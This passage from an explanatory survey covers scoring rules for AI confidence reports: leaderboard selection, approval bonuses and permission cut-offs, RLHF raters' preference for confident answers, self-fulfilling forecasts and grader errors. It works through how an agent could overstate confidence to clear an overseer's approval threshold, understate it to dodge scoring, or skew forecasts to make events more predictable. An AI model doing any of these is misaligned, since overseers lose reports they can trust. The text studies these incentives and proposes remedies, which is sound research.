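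The lotteries need many questions. Suppose a developer has ten models and wants a 95% chance of choosing one whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. By Frongillo and colleagues' bounds, about 29,600 questions are enough for the lotteries. If every model reported honestly anyway, picking the highest total score would need only about 1,060. Frongillo and colleagues close most of this gap by choosing the winner at random, with probabilities that change smoothly as the total scores change. A small change in one report then has only a small effect on who is likely to win, and entrants hurt their chances by reporting anything far from their beliefs. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends the lotteries to a setting where someone selects a forecaster in every round.

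### Keeping the model at the top of the leaderboard

Developers hold a contest of this kind when they keep the model or checkpoint (a copy saved during training) that scores best on a set of forecasting questions. Unlike Landgraf, a checkpoint is not usually given any information that it is in a contest. But choosing the highest score can favour exaggerated forecasts even if no model adjusts its forecasts to win.

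Two calculations show how this depends on the number of questions. In the first, every event has a true probability of 0.7. One model always reports 0.7 and another always reports 0.9. In the second, every event is a coin flip. One model always reports 0.5, while 100 others each report 0.7 or 0.3 at random on each question. In both, the events are independent and the highest log score wins.

| Number of questions | Chance that the 0.9 model beats the honest one | Chance that at least one of the 100 random models beats the honest one |
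|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 83% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The distortion fades over many questions, because luck averages out and the model with the best expected score gets the highest score. A hundred questions are plenty to compare two very different models but too few to choose among a hundred models. Real checkpoints from one training run make similar forecasts, so luck would separate them less than it separates the random models. Small exaggerations are harder to eliminate. After 100 questions, a model that always reports 0.71 still beats the honest 0.7 model 46% of the time.

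Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found a similar effect in simulated tournaments with many contestants and around 100 questions. When some contestants were very accurate, the winner was unlikely to be among the most accurate. Related questions worsen the problem, because a hundred questions that all depend on one election provide little more information than one.

The incentive to exaggerate is stronger for the developers. A team that wants to top a public leaderboard can make its model's forecasts more extreme before submitting them, much as Landgraf tuned a statistical model to win. If there are many independent questions, this would lower the chance of winning for a team with the best model, but it may still help a team that is behind.

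Witkowski, Frongillo and their colleagues offer proofs and an example of a human competitor, and Aldous offers simulations, but none of them tested whether AI models chosen from a leaderboard give more extreme forecasts than the models passed over. The nearest evidence comes from Bereket and Leskovec, who found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation drove reports to the ends of the scale. This division makes training resemble a contest for the closest report, but GRPO repeats that contest throughout training, whereas a developer may choose from a leaderboard only once.

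## Confidence reports that earn approval or permission

In a contest, the prize still depends on the score. A confidence report can also earn something directly. A company might let a coding agent change a file only if the agent reports at least 80% confidence that the change will work, and people who rate a chatbot's answers might prefer the ones that sound sure. The total reward is then

score + bonus(report),

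and honesty is the best policy for every belief only if the bonus is the same for every report.

To see why, suppose an agent believes it will succeed with probability p and reports r. The slope of the expected log score, derived earlier, simplifies to (p − r)/(r(1 − r)). With a smooth bonus h(r), the slope of the total is

(p − r)/(r(1 − r)) + h′(r).

At the honest report, r = p, the first term is zero and only h′(p) is left. If the bonus is rising there, a slightly higher report increases the expected total, because a small exaggeration lowers the expected score in proportion to its square but raises the bonus in proportion to its size. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove this for strictly proper scores in general.

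They also calculate the exaggeration for a small bonus. Under the Brier score, it is half the slope of the bonus, whatever the belief p. Under the log score, it is the slope times p(1 − p), so it is largest at 50% and shrinks towards both ends.

Suppose the chance of approval rises linearly from 0 at a report of 0.5 to 1 at a report of 1, and approval is worth 0.1 on the scale of the score, so the bonus has a slope of 0.2. An agent that believes 0.7 will report 0.80 under the Brier score and 0.739 under the log score. An agent that believes 0.95 will report 1 under the Brier score and 0.958 under the log score. Giving either score more weight reduces the exaggeration. An overseer who knows the bonus can infer a belief of 0.7 from a report of 0.739 under the log score, so a gradual bonus can leave the information in the report intact.

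### The price of permission

A cut-off does destroy information. Suppose the agent may act only if it reports at least 80%. An agent that believes less than that can report honestly and be refused, or report exactly 80%. (Going higher would cost more and earn nothing extra.) The cost of the overstatement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and report. For an agent that is 70% sure, it is

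0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.028.

| Belief | Expected log score lost by reporting 80% |
|---|---|
| 79% | 0.0003 |
| 70% | 0.028 |
| 60% | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.223 |

An agent gains by lying whenever the benefit of acting is larger than the expected loss in score. If acting is worth 0.1, every agent with a belief between about 60.5% and 80% will report 80%, and the overseer cannot tell them apart. Giving the score more weight narrows this range but never closes it, because the expected loss shrinks to zero as the belief approaches the cut-off.

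An overseer who knows how much the agent benefits from acting can raise the cut-off instead. If acting is worth 0.1 and the overseer wants to approve only agents that are at least 80% sure, it should require a report of about 93.5%. Reporting 93.5% lowers the expected score of an agent that is 80% sure by about 0.1, which matches the benefit. A less confident agent would lose more than it gained by reporting that high. The overseer then approves the right tasks, but a report of 93.5% can reflect any belief from 80% to 93.5%.

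Lovén and colleagues prove that a raised cut-off works in this way under the Brier score, and that when it works, no straight-line approval rule does as well. The overseer must raise the cut-off by the square root of the benefit of acting. If that benefit is more than 0.04, the cut-off in this example would have to exceed 100%, so no cut-off can separate the agents. The log score has no such limit, because its penalty for overconfidence grows without bound. If developers clip reports at 0.999, the method works for benefits up to about 0.88.

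### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

The trilemma in the paper's title concerns an agent that chooses an action as well as a report. The agent knows each action's chance of success, but the overseer sees only the report. The agent's payoff is

(weight on calibration × score) + (weight on autonomy × chance of approval × value of the task).

Lovén and colleagues call an agent helpful if it always chooses the most valuable action, calibrated if its report always equals the true chance of success, and autonomous if the overseer always approves. They assume that on some tasks the most valuable action's chance of success is below the cut-off, so no agent can be all three. An agent can choose the most valuable action and report honestly, but then the overseer blocks some of its work. It can choose the most valuable action and overstate its confidence. Or it can choose a safer, less valuable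 action that the overseer would approve on an honest report, if there is one.

This result holds for every strictly proper score, but it follows largely from the assumption that an honest report would fail the test, since an agent then cannot both report honestly and pass. The incentive calculation also shows when an agent that wants the most valuable action approved does best by giving up calibration.

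The result also requires a stricter form of calibration than usual. As shown earlier, a forecaster that always reports the base rate has a perfect ECE. An agent with a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and 70% on the other half could therefore report 82.5% every time and pass an 80% cut-off even on the 70% tasks, which the overseer wanted to stop.

Even when overstatement shows up in the frequencies, detecting it can take many tasks. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the overstatement. By the paper's bound, about 600 tasks are enough to detect an overstatement of 10 percentage points with a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a missed detection. For an overstatement of 2 points, about 15,000 are enough.

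It is less certain that training would produce the overstatement. Lovén and colleagues prove, again only for the Brier score, that RL pushes an honest model's average report upwards if its reports vary symmetrically around that average. Real reports can't be quite symmetric because they must stay between 0 and 1, and the paper gives asymmetric examples in which the effect disappears or reverses. A model that starts out honest may also stay honest when there is a sharp cut-off. If the cut-off is 80%, moving from 70% to 72% slightly lowers the model's expected score without reaching it, so training can reinforce overstatement only if the model sometimes happens to report 80%.

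### An experiment without training

Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive by selecting among a model's answers. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. For each task, a program sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest payoff, which was the negative Brier score plus a bonus if the confidence reached the cut-off. They tested all 540 combinations of six sample sizes, six bonus sizes, three cut-offs and five random seeds.

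The main results below use a cut-off of 0.7. Cohen's d is a difference divided by a standard deviation, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. "Hard tasks" are tasks where the model's success rate was below the cut-off.

| Comparison | Result | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bonus against no bonus, best of 32 answers | Brier score 41% worse | 1.10 |
| Best of 32 answers against a single answer, no bonus | Brier score 50% better | 1.31 |
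| Hard tasks against other tasks, with a bonus | Overstatement mostly on hard tasks | 5.35 |

With the bonus, 65.8% of the selected confidences on hard tasks were between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% for single answers. Overstatement rose with the size of the bonus, then levelled off. All five of the paper's hypothesis tests had the same outcome on two other small models. The first effect in the table had a d of 0.76 on one of these models and 1.06 on the other.

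The largest effect, the contrast between hard and other tasks, is the least informative about the payoff. It was even larger (6.47) when the program picked answers at random, because the model was already overconfident on hard tasks. The other effects disappeared under random selection, so the payoff caused them.

But the experimenters' program applied the bonus, and the model never learned about it. The "reports" were the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, not confidence levels the model stated. The experimenters used this measure because the model had stated 100% confidence in 93% of an earlier set of selected answers and 95% confidence in the rest. The experiment therefore shows that selecting real answers by score plus bonus favours those with overstated confidence, but not whether a model trained on that payoff would learn to overstate.

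### Taking the benefit away from the reporter

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which give up some autonomy. In one, called commitment, the overseer decides before any reports which tasks the agent may do alone, and the agent hands the rest to a person or a stronger system. No value is lost if the delegate does as well as the agent's best action. However, the proof assumes that something forces the agent to report honestly and follow the rule. The payoff alone would still reward overstating confidence, so the remedy does little for an overseer who can't enforce these conditions.

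The other is to separate the agent that acts from the one that reports. A second model, the critic, reports the probability that the first model's action will succeed, and developers train the critic on its score alone. The critic gains nothing from approval, so honest reporting is its best strategy even without enforcement. The drawbacks are that blocked tasks remain undone and that the critic has to know as much about the action's chances as the agent does. Small errors also matter more for safety than for the score. The share of tasks the critic wrongly lets through grows roughly in proportion to its typical error, while the loss in Brier score depends on the squared error, so that share can be substantial when the loss is still tiny.

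An older remedy keeps a single reporter and deducts from its score whatever it gains from the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the indoor venue. The mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus the forecaster's gain, so the gain and the deduction cancel and only the proper score remains. The forecaster doesn't need to know how likely rain must be for the mayor to move the ceremony indoors.

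The mayor does need to know the size of the gain. Boutilier proves that if the mayor knows each possible gain to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can benefit from lying by at most 2δ. Under the log score, a lie of size d lowers the forecaster's expected score by at least 2d². A range of 0.01 therefore limits the benefit from lying to 0.02 and the size of the lie to 10 percentage points.

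Developers set the rewards of the agents they train, so they are in a better position than the mayor. They can split the training as described earlier, using the reward for acting to train only the actions and the score to train only the report. Deducting the reward from the whole run would remove the agent's incentive to do the task.

### Blocked actions have no outcome

The trilemma's model scores every report, including those on blocked actions. In practice, nobody may find out whether a blocked change to a file would have worked. If the overseer gives blocked tasks a score of 0, the log score rewards understatement. An agent that is 85% sure expects a score of −0.423 if it reports honestly. If it reports 79%, the action is blocked and it earns 0, the best possible score. Unless acting is worth more than 0.423 to the agent, it does better by reporting 79%.

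Economists studied this problem in markets that inform decisions. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast, but only for the option it chooses. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert claims that wind has almost no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert's expected payment for correcting the solar forecast is 0.231 under the log score.

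Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly optimal if the decision follows from the forecast with certainty. Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen, at least when several experts take part, and that dividing the score by this chance restores honesty. An overseer could, for example, let 5% of low-confidence actions through at random and multiply their scores by 20. The expected score is then the same as if the overseer had scored every action. (Their formal definition excludes the log score because it can be minus infinity, but they note that the results extend easily.)

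The drawback is that the overseer sometimes allows an action it expects to fail. Rare scores multiplied by 20 would also make training noisier. Where possible, running blocked actions in a test environment would avoid much of the harm. These measures don't help if the agent also benefits from permission, because reporting higher confidence still makes approval more likely.

### Approval from human raters

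The bonus can also come from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Developers usually fit the reward model by log loss on the raters' choices. By Gibbs' inequality, the expected loss is lowest when the model accurately estimates which answer raters prefer. If raters like confident wording, an accurate reward model will score it higher.

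*The Polite Liar* (2025) cites studies published between 2020 and 2022 to argue that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer from a standard test set, one with a random confidence from 7 to 10 attached and the other with a confidence from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. In line with this, the chatbots' stated confidence was spread out before preference training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

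The copies differed only in the number, so better answers cannot explain the preference for confident ones. The test is weaker evidence about people's preferences, because the data used to train reward models seldom include numerical confidences. The reward models may have been carrying over a preference for confident wording or for high numbers.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. Compared with ordinary preference training, it lowered a small Llama model's ECE on grade-school mathematics by 0.064 and raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The second removes the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the reward model rates the answer. It then pays

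rating + 2 × (rating − average rating) × (s − 0.5).

This also improved calibration in their experiments, but it is not a proper score. For an answer rated 1 point above average, a confidence of 0.7 adds 0.4 to the reward and a confidence of 1 adds 1. The reward is linear in the confidence s, so the best report is always 0 or 1, as it was for the stationmasters paid $50 times their stated probability. Both corrections also use raters' preferences in place of correctness.

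These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently, but there are signs that the underlying pressures remain. Moon's 2026 comparison of open training recipes, described earlier, found more overconfidence after preference training, though in token probabilities, not stated confidence. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 3,075 people in which a majority came to prefer a flattering AI because it made them feel understood. This preference for agreement may or may not extend to confident wording.

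A model's overconfidence does not by itself show that raters like confidence. Tan and colleagues trained three small models by RL without human ratings, and rewarding only correctness generally left them more overconfident than the other rewards tested. Rewards based on the Brier score gave good calibration. A correctness reward does not favor high confidence, but it also does not correct a model that already tends to state it. Wang and colleagues still treated overconfidence in reasoning models as an open problem in September 2026. Their fine-tuning to correct it, described earlier, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

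Developers who want both human approval and honest probabilities can hide the stated number from the reward model, as in the second correction, and train the number on the log score of whether the answer was right, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did. The approval bonus for a given answer then doesn't depend on the reported number, so it no longer gives the model a reason to misreport. The reward model would still score the answer's wording, and could still give "certainly" a higher score than "probably".

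## Forecasts that change what they predict

Even without a bonus for sounding sure, a forecast can be distorted if people read it and act on it. A newspaper that publishes a high probability of a bank run gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money. A forecast of rising infections may lead a government to impose measures that stop the rise. Researchers call forecasts like these performative predictions. Gibbs' inequality doesn't cover them, because it applies only when the report doesn't change the probability of the event.

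The forecaster here changes the event only by publishing a number, whereas an agent that fails on purpose after reporting a low probability of success changes it through its later actions.

### Accurate once announced

Let f(r) be the probability of the event after the forecaster announces r. If the event is rain tomorrow, f(r) is the same for every r, but if it is a bank run, f(r) varies with r, so the forecaster has no single probability to report. The nearest thing to an honest forecast is a fixed point of f, meaning a report with f(r) = r, which is still accurate after everybody has reacted to it.

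Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a certain bank. Readers respond so that the true probability becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5 × (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The last term is zero only at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so only those three forecasts are accurate once announced. Announcing 50% calms depositors a little, and the probability falls to 47.6%. Announcing 70% alarms them, and the probability rises to 71.8%.

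If f has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point. It has only one if a change in the report always moves the true probability by at most some fixed fraction of that change.

### Why the best report overshoots

If reporting r makes the event's probability f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, the only accurate report is 0.6. The expected log score of any report r is the expected score of an accurate forecast when the event has probability f(r), minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f(r) and r.

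| Report | True probability after the report | Score of an accurate forecast at that probability | Cost of misreporting | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.688 | 0.005 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.673 | 0 | −0.673 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.647 | 0.006 | −0.653 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | −0.602 | 0.036 | −0.638 |
| 0.95 | 0.775 | −0.533 | 0.181 | −0.714 |

The best report is about 0.82, although the event then has a probability of only 0.71. Honest forecasters get higher log scores on predictable events than on unpredictable ones, as the U-shaped curve of honest scores showed. Moving the report from 0.6 to 0.82 makes the event more predictable, which raises the expected score by 0.071, while the misreport lowers it by only 0.036.

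Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives the size of the error at the best report:

r − f(r) = f′(r) × r(1 − r) × ln(r/(1 − r))

Here f′(r) is the influence, the rate at which the true probability changes with the report. The logarithm is positive above 0.5 and negative below it, so if raising the report raises the true probability, the forecaster exaggerates, reporting a probability too close to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If raising the report lowers the true probability, the forecaster reports a probability too close to 0.5. With f(r) = 0.9 − 0.5r, for example, the accurate report is again 0.6, but the report with the best expected score is about 0.575, which makes the true probability about 0.61. In both cases the forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable.

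For the bank, accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected log score, −0.325, so neither a safe bank nor a ruined one has a scoring advantage. But the forecaster can score higher by being inaccurate. Its best report is about 97%, which makes a run 94% likely and has an expected score of −0.252. The best reassuring report, about 5.5%, makes a run 8.6% likely and has an expected score of −0.301. The alarming report scores higher because, in this example, alarming depositors can make the outcome slightly more certain than calming them can.

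The Brier score gives a worse result in the simpler case. With f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, the squared terms cancel and the expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1r. This is lowest at r = 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting certainty about an event that will happen 80% of the time.

### Could another scoring rule fix this?

In the formula for the error, r(1 − r) × ln(r/(1 − r)) is the slope of the curve of honest scores divided by its curvature. Every smooth strictly proper rule has a similar term. An accurate report can be optimal only if the influence is zero at that report or the report is at the bottom of the curve, which is 0.5 for the log score.

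Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the scoring rule is smooth and strictly proper, and that f is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, so that no particular value or slope of f has a positive probability. Then, with probability 1, no report is both optimal and accurate, except possibly one that gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The error can still be small. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error in the reported probability is at most about 0.22 times the largest influence under the log score. (They give 0.316 because they measure distance across both outcomes together, which multiplies the error by the square root of 2.) The worst case occurs at a report of 0.824, so the example with an influence of 0.5 is close to the worst case. For the Brier score, the limit is 0.5 times the largest influence.

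The log score has another advantage for probabilities near 0 and 1. The best report under the Brier score is often exactly 0 or 1, even when the true probability is neither. The log score keeps the error in the log-odds finite, though the error can still matter for rare events. For example, with an influence of 0.1, when the best report is 0.1%, the true probability is 0.17%.

For two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows an upper limit on the influence. The rule uses an exponential curve of honest scores, e^(Kr). The curve's slope divided by its curvature is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the influence divided by K. To keep the error within one percentage point when the influence can reach 0.5, K has to be 50.

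The penalties for misreporting then become extremely uneven. With K at 50, the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,200 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A model trained on this score would have almost no incentive to be accurate near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential curve also rises from one end to the other, so the highest of several fixed points gets the best score. For the bank, that is a 90% chance of a run, though reversing the curve would give the best score to 10%.

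With three or more outcomes, no choice of proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f whose influence is within a given limit. With three outcomes, the honest scores form a bowl over the triangle of possible forecasts, and the forecaster can move its report along a contour of the bowl. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an f for which each such move shifts the true probabilities uphill. When the influence is small, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the influence.

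They also simulated events with five outcomes under the Brier score, using 1,000 random linear functions to model how the forecast influences the outcome probabilities. In the 948 cases where the calculation finished in time, the average distance between the best report and the resulting true probabilities was 0.100, and the median was 0.076. A distance of 0.1 could mean overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. These simulations show that errors of this size are easy to produce, but because the influence was arbitrary, they don't establish that real forecasts contain them.

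### Training that ignores influence

All of these results concern a forecaster that finds the report with the highest expected score, taking its own influence on the outcome into account. Many training methods instead treat each outcome as fixed data and fit the model to it.

For example, a model might forecast a recurring event that happens with probability f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r when the model announces r, and its developer might retrain it after each round to match the observed frequency. If the model first announces 0.82, the event happens 71% of the time. The retrained model announces 0.71, and the frequency falls to 65.5%. It then announces 0.655, and the frequency falls to 62.75%. The announcements approach 0.6, which is the accurate report. Repeated retraining converges from any starting point if the influence is always below some limit smaller than 1.

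The same is true of direct training on live outcomes. The average update is the slope derived earlier for an event with a fixed probability, with f(r) in place of that probability:

(f(r) − r)/(r(1 − r)),

which is zero only at a fixed point. The slope of the expected score has an additional term, f′(r) × ln(r/(1 − r)), because raising the report also changes how often each outcome occurs. Direct training leaves this term out. At a report of 0.6, the term equals 0.203, and it is the whole reason for exaggerating.

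Reinforcement learning can restore the incentive to influence the outcome, because it uses the size of the score instead of its slope. If reporting 0.82 makes the forecast more likely to succeed, the scores include that benefit, so RL moves the model towards reporting 0.82.

| Training method | Does it reward influence? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, or any training on outcomes recorded before the model's forecast | No |
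| Direct training on live outcomes, each treated as fixed | No |
| RL in which each published report is scored on the outcome that follows it | Yes |
| Keeping the checkpoint that scores best after its forecasts are published | Yes |

Most of the RL forecasters described earlier trained on questions already settled, so their forecasts could not affect the answers. *FutureWorld* uses events that are still unfolding, but a training forecast can influence those events only if someone outside the training process acts on it.

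The incentive to influence the outcome also depends on how RL compares reports. If the developer publishes two sampled reports, 0.60 and 0.62, before two separate events of the same kind, 0.62 scores 0.004 higher on average, because it makes its event slightly more certain. If the developer instead publishes one of them at random and scores both on the single outcome that follows, 0.62 scores 0.0004 lower on average. The change in the probability now affects both scores, so the advantage of influencing it almost disappears. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, would have a similar effect if the whole group shared one outcome.

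Oesterheld and colleagues add that a model trained without any reward for influence might still pursue some other objective on new questions. They also warn that if a developer searches over training settings and keeps those with the best total score on live events, the search rewards influence even if no single training update does.

This kind of training still has to end at some fixed point, and the starting forecast determines which. In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 50% leads towards 10%, and retraining from 70% leads towards 90%. A forecast of 60% is accurate but unstable, because after a slight change, retraining moves the forecast further from 60%. The method doesn't select the 90% forecast because of its score, but a model that happens to be initialised above 60% could still help cause a run.

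The evidence that forecasters would exploit their influence comes from proofs and simulations of ideal score-maximisers, and does not establish that any language model has learned to do so. It would be straightforward to test this directly by training a model by RL on the log score, with its report r setting the probability of a simulated event to 0.3 + 0.5r. The test would show whether the model's reports settle near 0.60, where the report matches the event's probability, or near 0.82, where the expected score is highest.

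### Asking a different question

One proposed remedy is to ask the forecaster how likely the event would be if nobody read its answer. Oesterheld and colleagues attribute this approach to Armstrong and O'Rorke, who wrote about safe uses of AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions. A developer could withhold some of these forecasts at random and score only those. No forecast could then influence an outcome used for scoring, so Gibbs' inequality would apply again.

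But people do read the answer, and Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the forecast then describes a situation that no longer exists. If the bank has a 30% chance of a run when nobody reads a forecast, 30% is the honest answer to the question, but the chance falls to 24.6% once the newspaper prints it. This may be tolerable when the forecast has little influence, but when its influence is strong, readers need to know what will happen after they have read it.

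Conditional forecasts take the reader's response into account. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2, and many infections occur if and only if there is no distancing. A forecast above 1/2 therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast is accurate. This is possible because f, which maps the forecast to the true probability, jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2.

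But the forecaster can say that many infections are certain without distancing and will not occur with it. Both statements are right whatever the officials decide. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for each of several emission scenarios. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can cause which, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition accounts for every connection between the forecast and the outcome. Conditioning on official policy is not enough if the public also reacts to the infection forecast by staying at home.

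A score may fail to elicit an accurate conditional forecast even when one exists. The forecaster may still gain by steering people towards the condition under which its score will be highest, as the expert who talked a company out of wind energy did. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores fail in general for this reason, and they propose two solutions. When the forecast informs a known decision, they add a suitably scaled proper score to a score based on the decision-maker's benefit. Their more general method bases the score on an unbiased estimate of the divergence between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about.

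This second method removes the part of the score that rewards certainty. The expected Brier penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), and the forecaster can reduce the last term by making the event more predictable. If the same announcement leads to two independent outcomes x₁ and x₂, each 1 or 0, the product (r − x₁)(r − x₂) has an expected value of (r − p)². With f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, this penalty is lowest at the accurate report of 0.6. Two independent outcomes may be available when the same forecast goes to many similar customers, but a forecast of whether a particular bank will suffer a run this month has only one outcome.

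### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence readers but wants to stop the forecaster from choosing among several accurate answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the reply, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once announced. By picking any of these numbers, the forecaster decides something about the company's future that the founder did not ask it to.

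Heitzig's forecaster reports a set of probabilities instead. If a reader acts on any part of the set, the resulting probability must still lie in the full set. Each probability in the set must also be one that would result from acting on some part of it. A theorem about ordered collections guarantees that a smallest set with these properties exists, so the rule leaves the forecaster no choice about which set to report.

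To compute it, the forecaster starts from the probability of success if it declines to answer, here 40%. It adds the probability that announcing 40% would produce, then the probabilities that announcing combinations of these would produce, and continues until no new ones appear. The smallest interval runs from the 40% baseline to the 10% fixed point that repeated asking would reach, provided that higher forecasts never reduce the chance of success and that announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than announcing some number in it would.

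In the version that Heitzig works out numerically, ambiguity in the forecast itself unsettles the founder. The smallest set covers 10% to about 26%, with scattered points up to 40%. It omits the two optimistic fixed points because the baseline is below the 80% tipping point. A variant that must include every fixed point gives 10% to 90%. The founder therefore gets either an answer that leaves out her best prospects or one that tells her very little. This makes the method better suited to cases where giving the forecaster discretion is dangerous than to cases where the reader needs a number.

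### Scientist AI

LawZero, an AI safety research organisation, is developing a system called Scientist AI that is meant to predict without preferring any outcome. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scientist AI* that a predictor that ignores its own influence on events will make systematic errors, while one that takes it into account may have an incentive to make its predictions come true. They propose asking the predictor how likely the event would be if its forecast were q, for many values of q. This question takes the reader's reaction into account, unlike the question about an unread forecast.

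*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a formal design with two parts. The Predictor estimates probabilities, including the effect of announcing each possible answer. Separate code, called the Scaffold, decides what to publish. For the event with f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, a perfect Predictor would estimate that announcing q leads to a probability of 0.3 + 0.5q, and the Scaffold would look for the q that equals the probability it leads to, which is 0.6. If no such q exists, the Scaffold can publish the answer closest to the probability it leads to.

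Training moves the Predictor towards the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and a prior, the starting assumptions about how the world works. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of publishing an answer, whether in the training objective, the updates or the choice of checkpoint. Developers may add records of what happened after a forecast to the data for another training run, but may not use them to reward the current model. These restrictions rule out the two methods in the earlier table that reward influence.

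When there are several fixed points, the Scaffold still has to choose one. Bengio and colleagues require it to follow explicit rules that people can audit, and they allow it to prefer the safer answer. Under such a rule, it would presumably publish 10% for the bank. This choice is deliberately meant to influence depositors, but it is made in code that people can inspect, not in the network's weights. Heitzig offers his set-valued answer as an alternative rule that requires no judgement about which outcome is better.

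Even without a reward for influence, a model could accidentally learn to steer events. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with a similar training loss, and the other is how far training can increase that share. They argue that both should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors that nothing in training favours. The argument is weaker for harm from a single forecast, because it concerns outcomes that need many errors or very large ones. A modest exaggeration in one widely read bank forecast might do harm without either.

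The design also depends on the Predictor knowing f. When a newspaper announces 10%, nobody observes what would have happened if it had announced 60% or 90%, so the Predictor's answers for those cases are never checked directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect results and adding the outcomes to the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

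## Answers the grader cannot check

Unlike a forecast of a bank run, many answers that AI systems give can't be checked against a clear outcome. Graders make mistakes, and for some questions nobody can give a reliable verdict.

### The probability of being marked correct

Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b. If an answer has probability p of being right, the grader will accept it with probability

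g = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

The log score elicits the probability that the grader marks the answer correct, not the probability p that it is correct. If the grader accepts every correct answer (b = 0) and 40% of wrong ones (a = 0.4), the best report at p = 0.5 is 0.7, and honestly reporting 0.5 lowers the expected score by 0.082. Even when the answer is certainly wrong, the best report is 0.4.

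Error rates of this size occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of grader errors in RL. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If these errors struck at random, the log score would elicit the following reports:

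| Chance that the answer is right | Best report, rule-based checker | Best report, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 39% |
| 50% | 45% | 59% |
| 90% | 81% | 79% |

A developer who knows a and b can undo random errors. One way is to convert each report afterwards, using p = (g − a)/(1 − a − b). Another is to correct the score so that the model reports p in the first place. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give such a correction. If S₁ is the score a report would earn for a right answer and S₀ the score for a wrong one, the forecaster receives

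- [(1 − a)S₁ − bS₀] / (1 − a − b) if the grader accepts the answer
- [(1 − b)S₀ − aS₁] / (1 − a − b) if the grader rejects it.

A right answer receives S₁ on average over the grader's errors, and a wrong one receives S₀. In the example with a = 0.4, a report of 0.7 now scores −0.357 if the answer is accepted and −1.769 if it is rejected. Its expected score is −0.780, compared with −0.693 for the honest report of 0.5.

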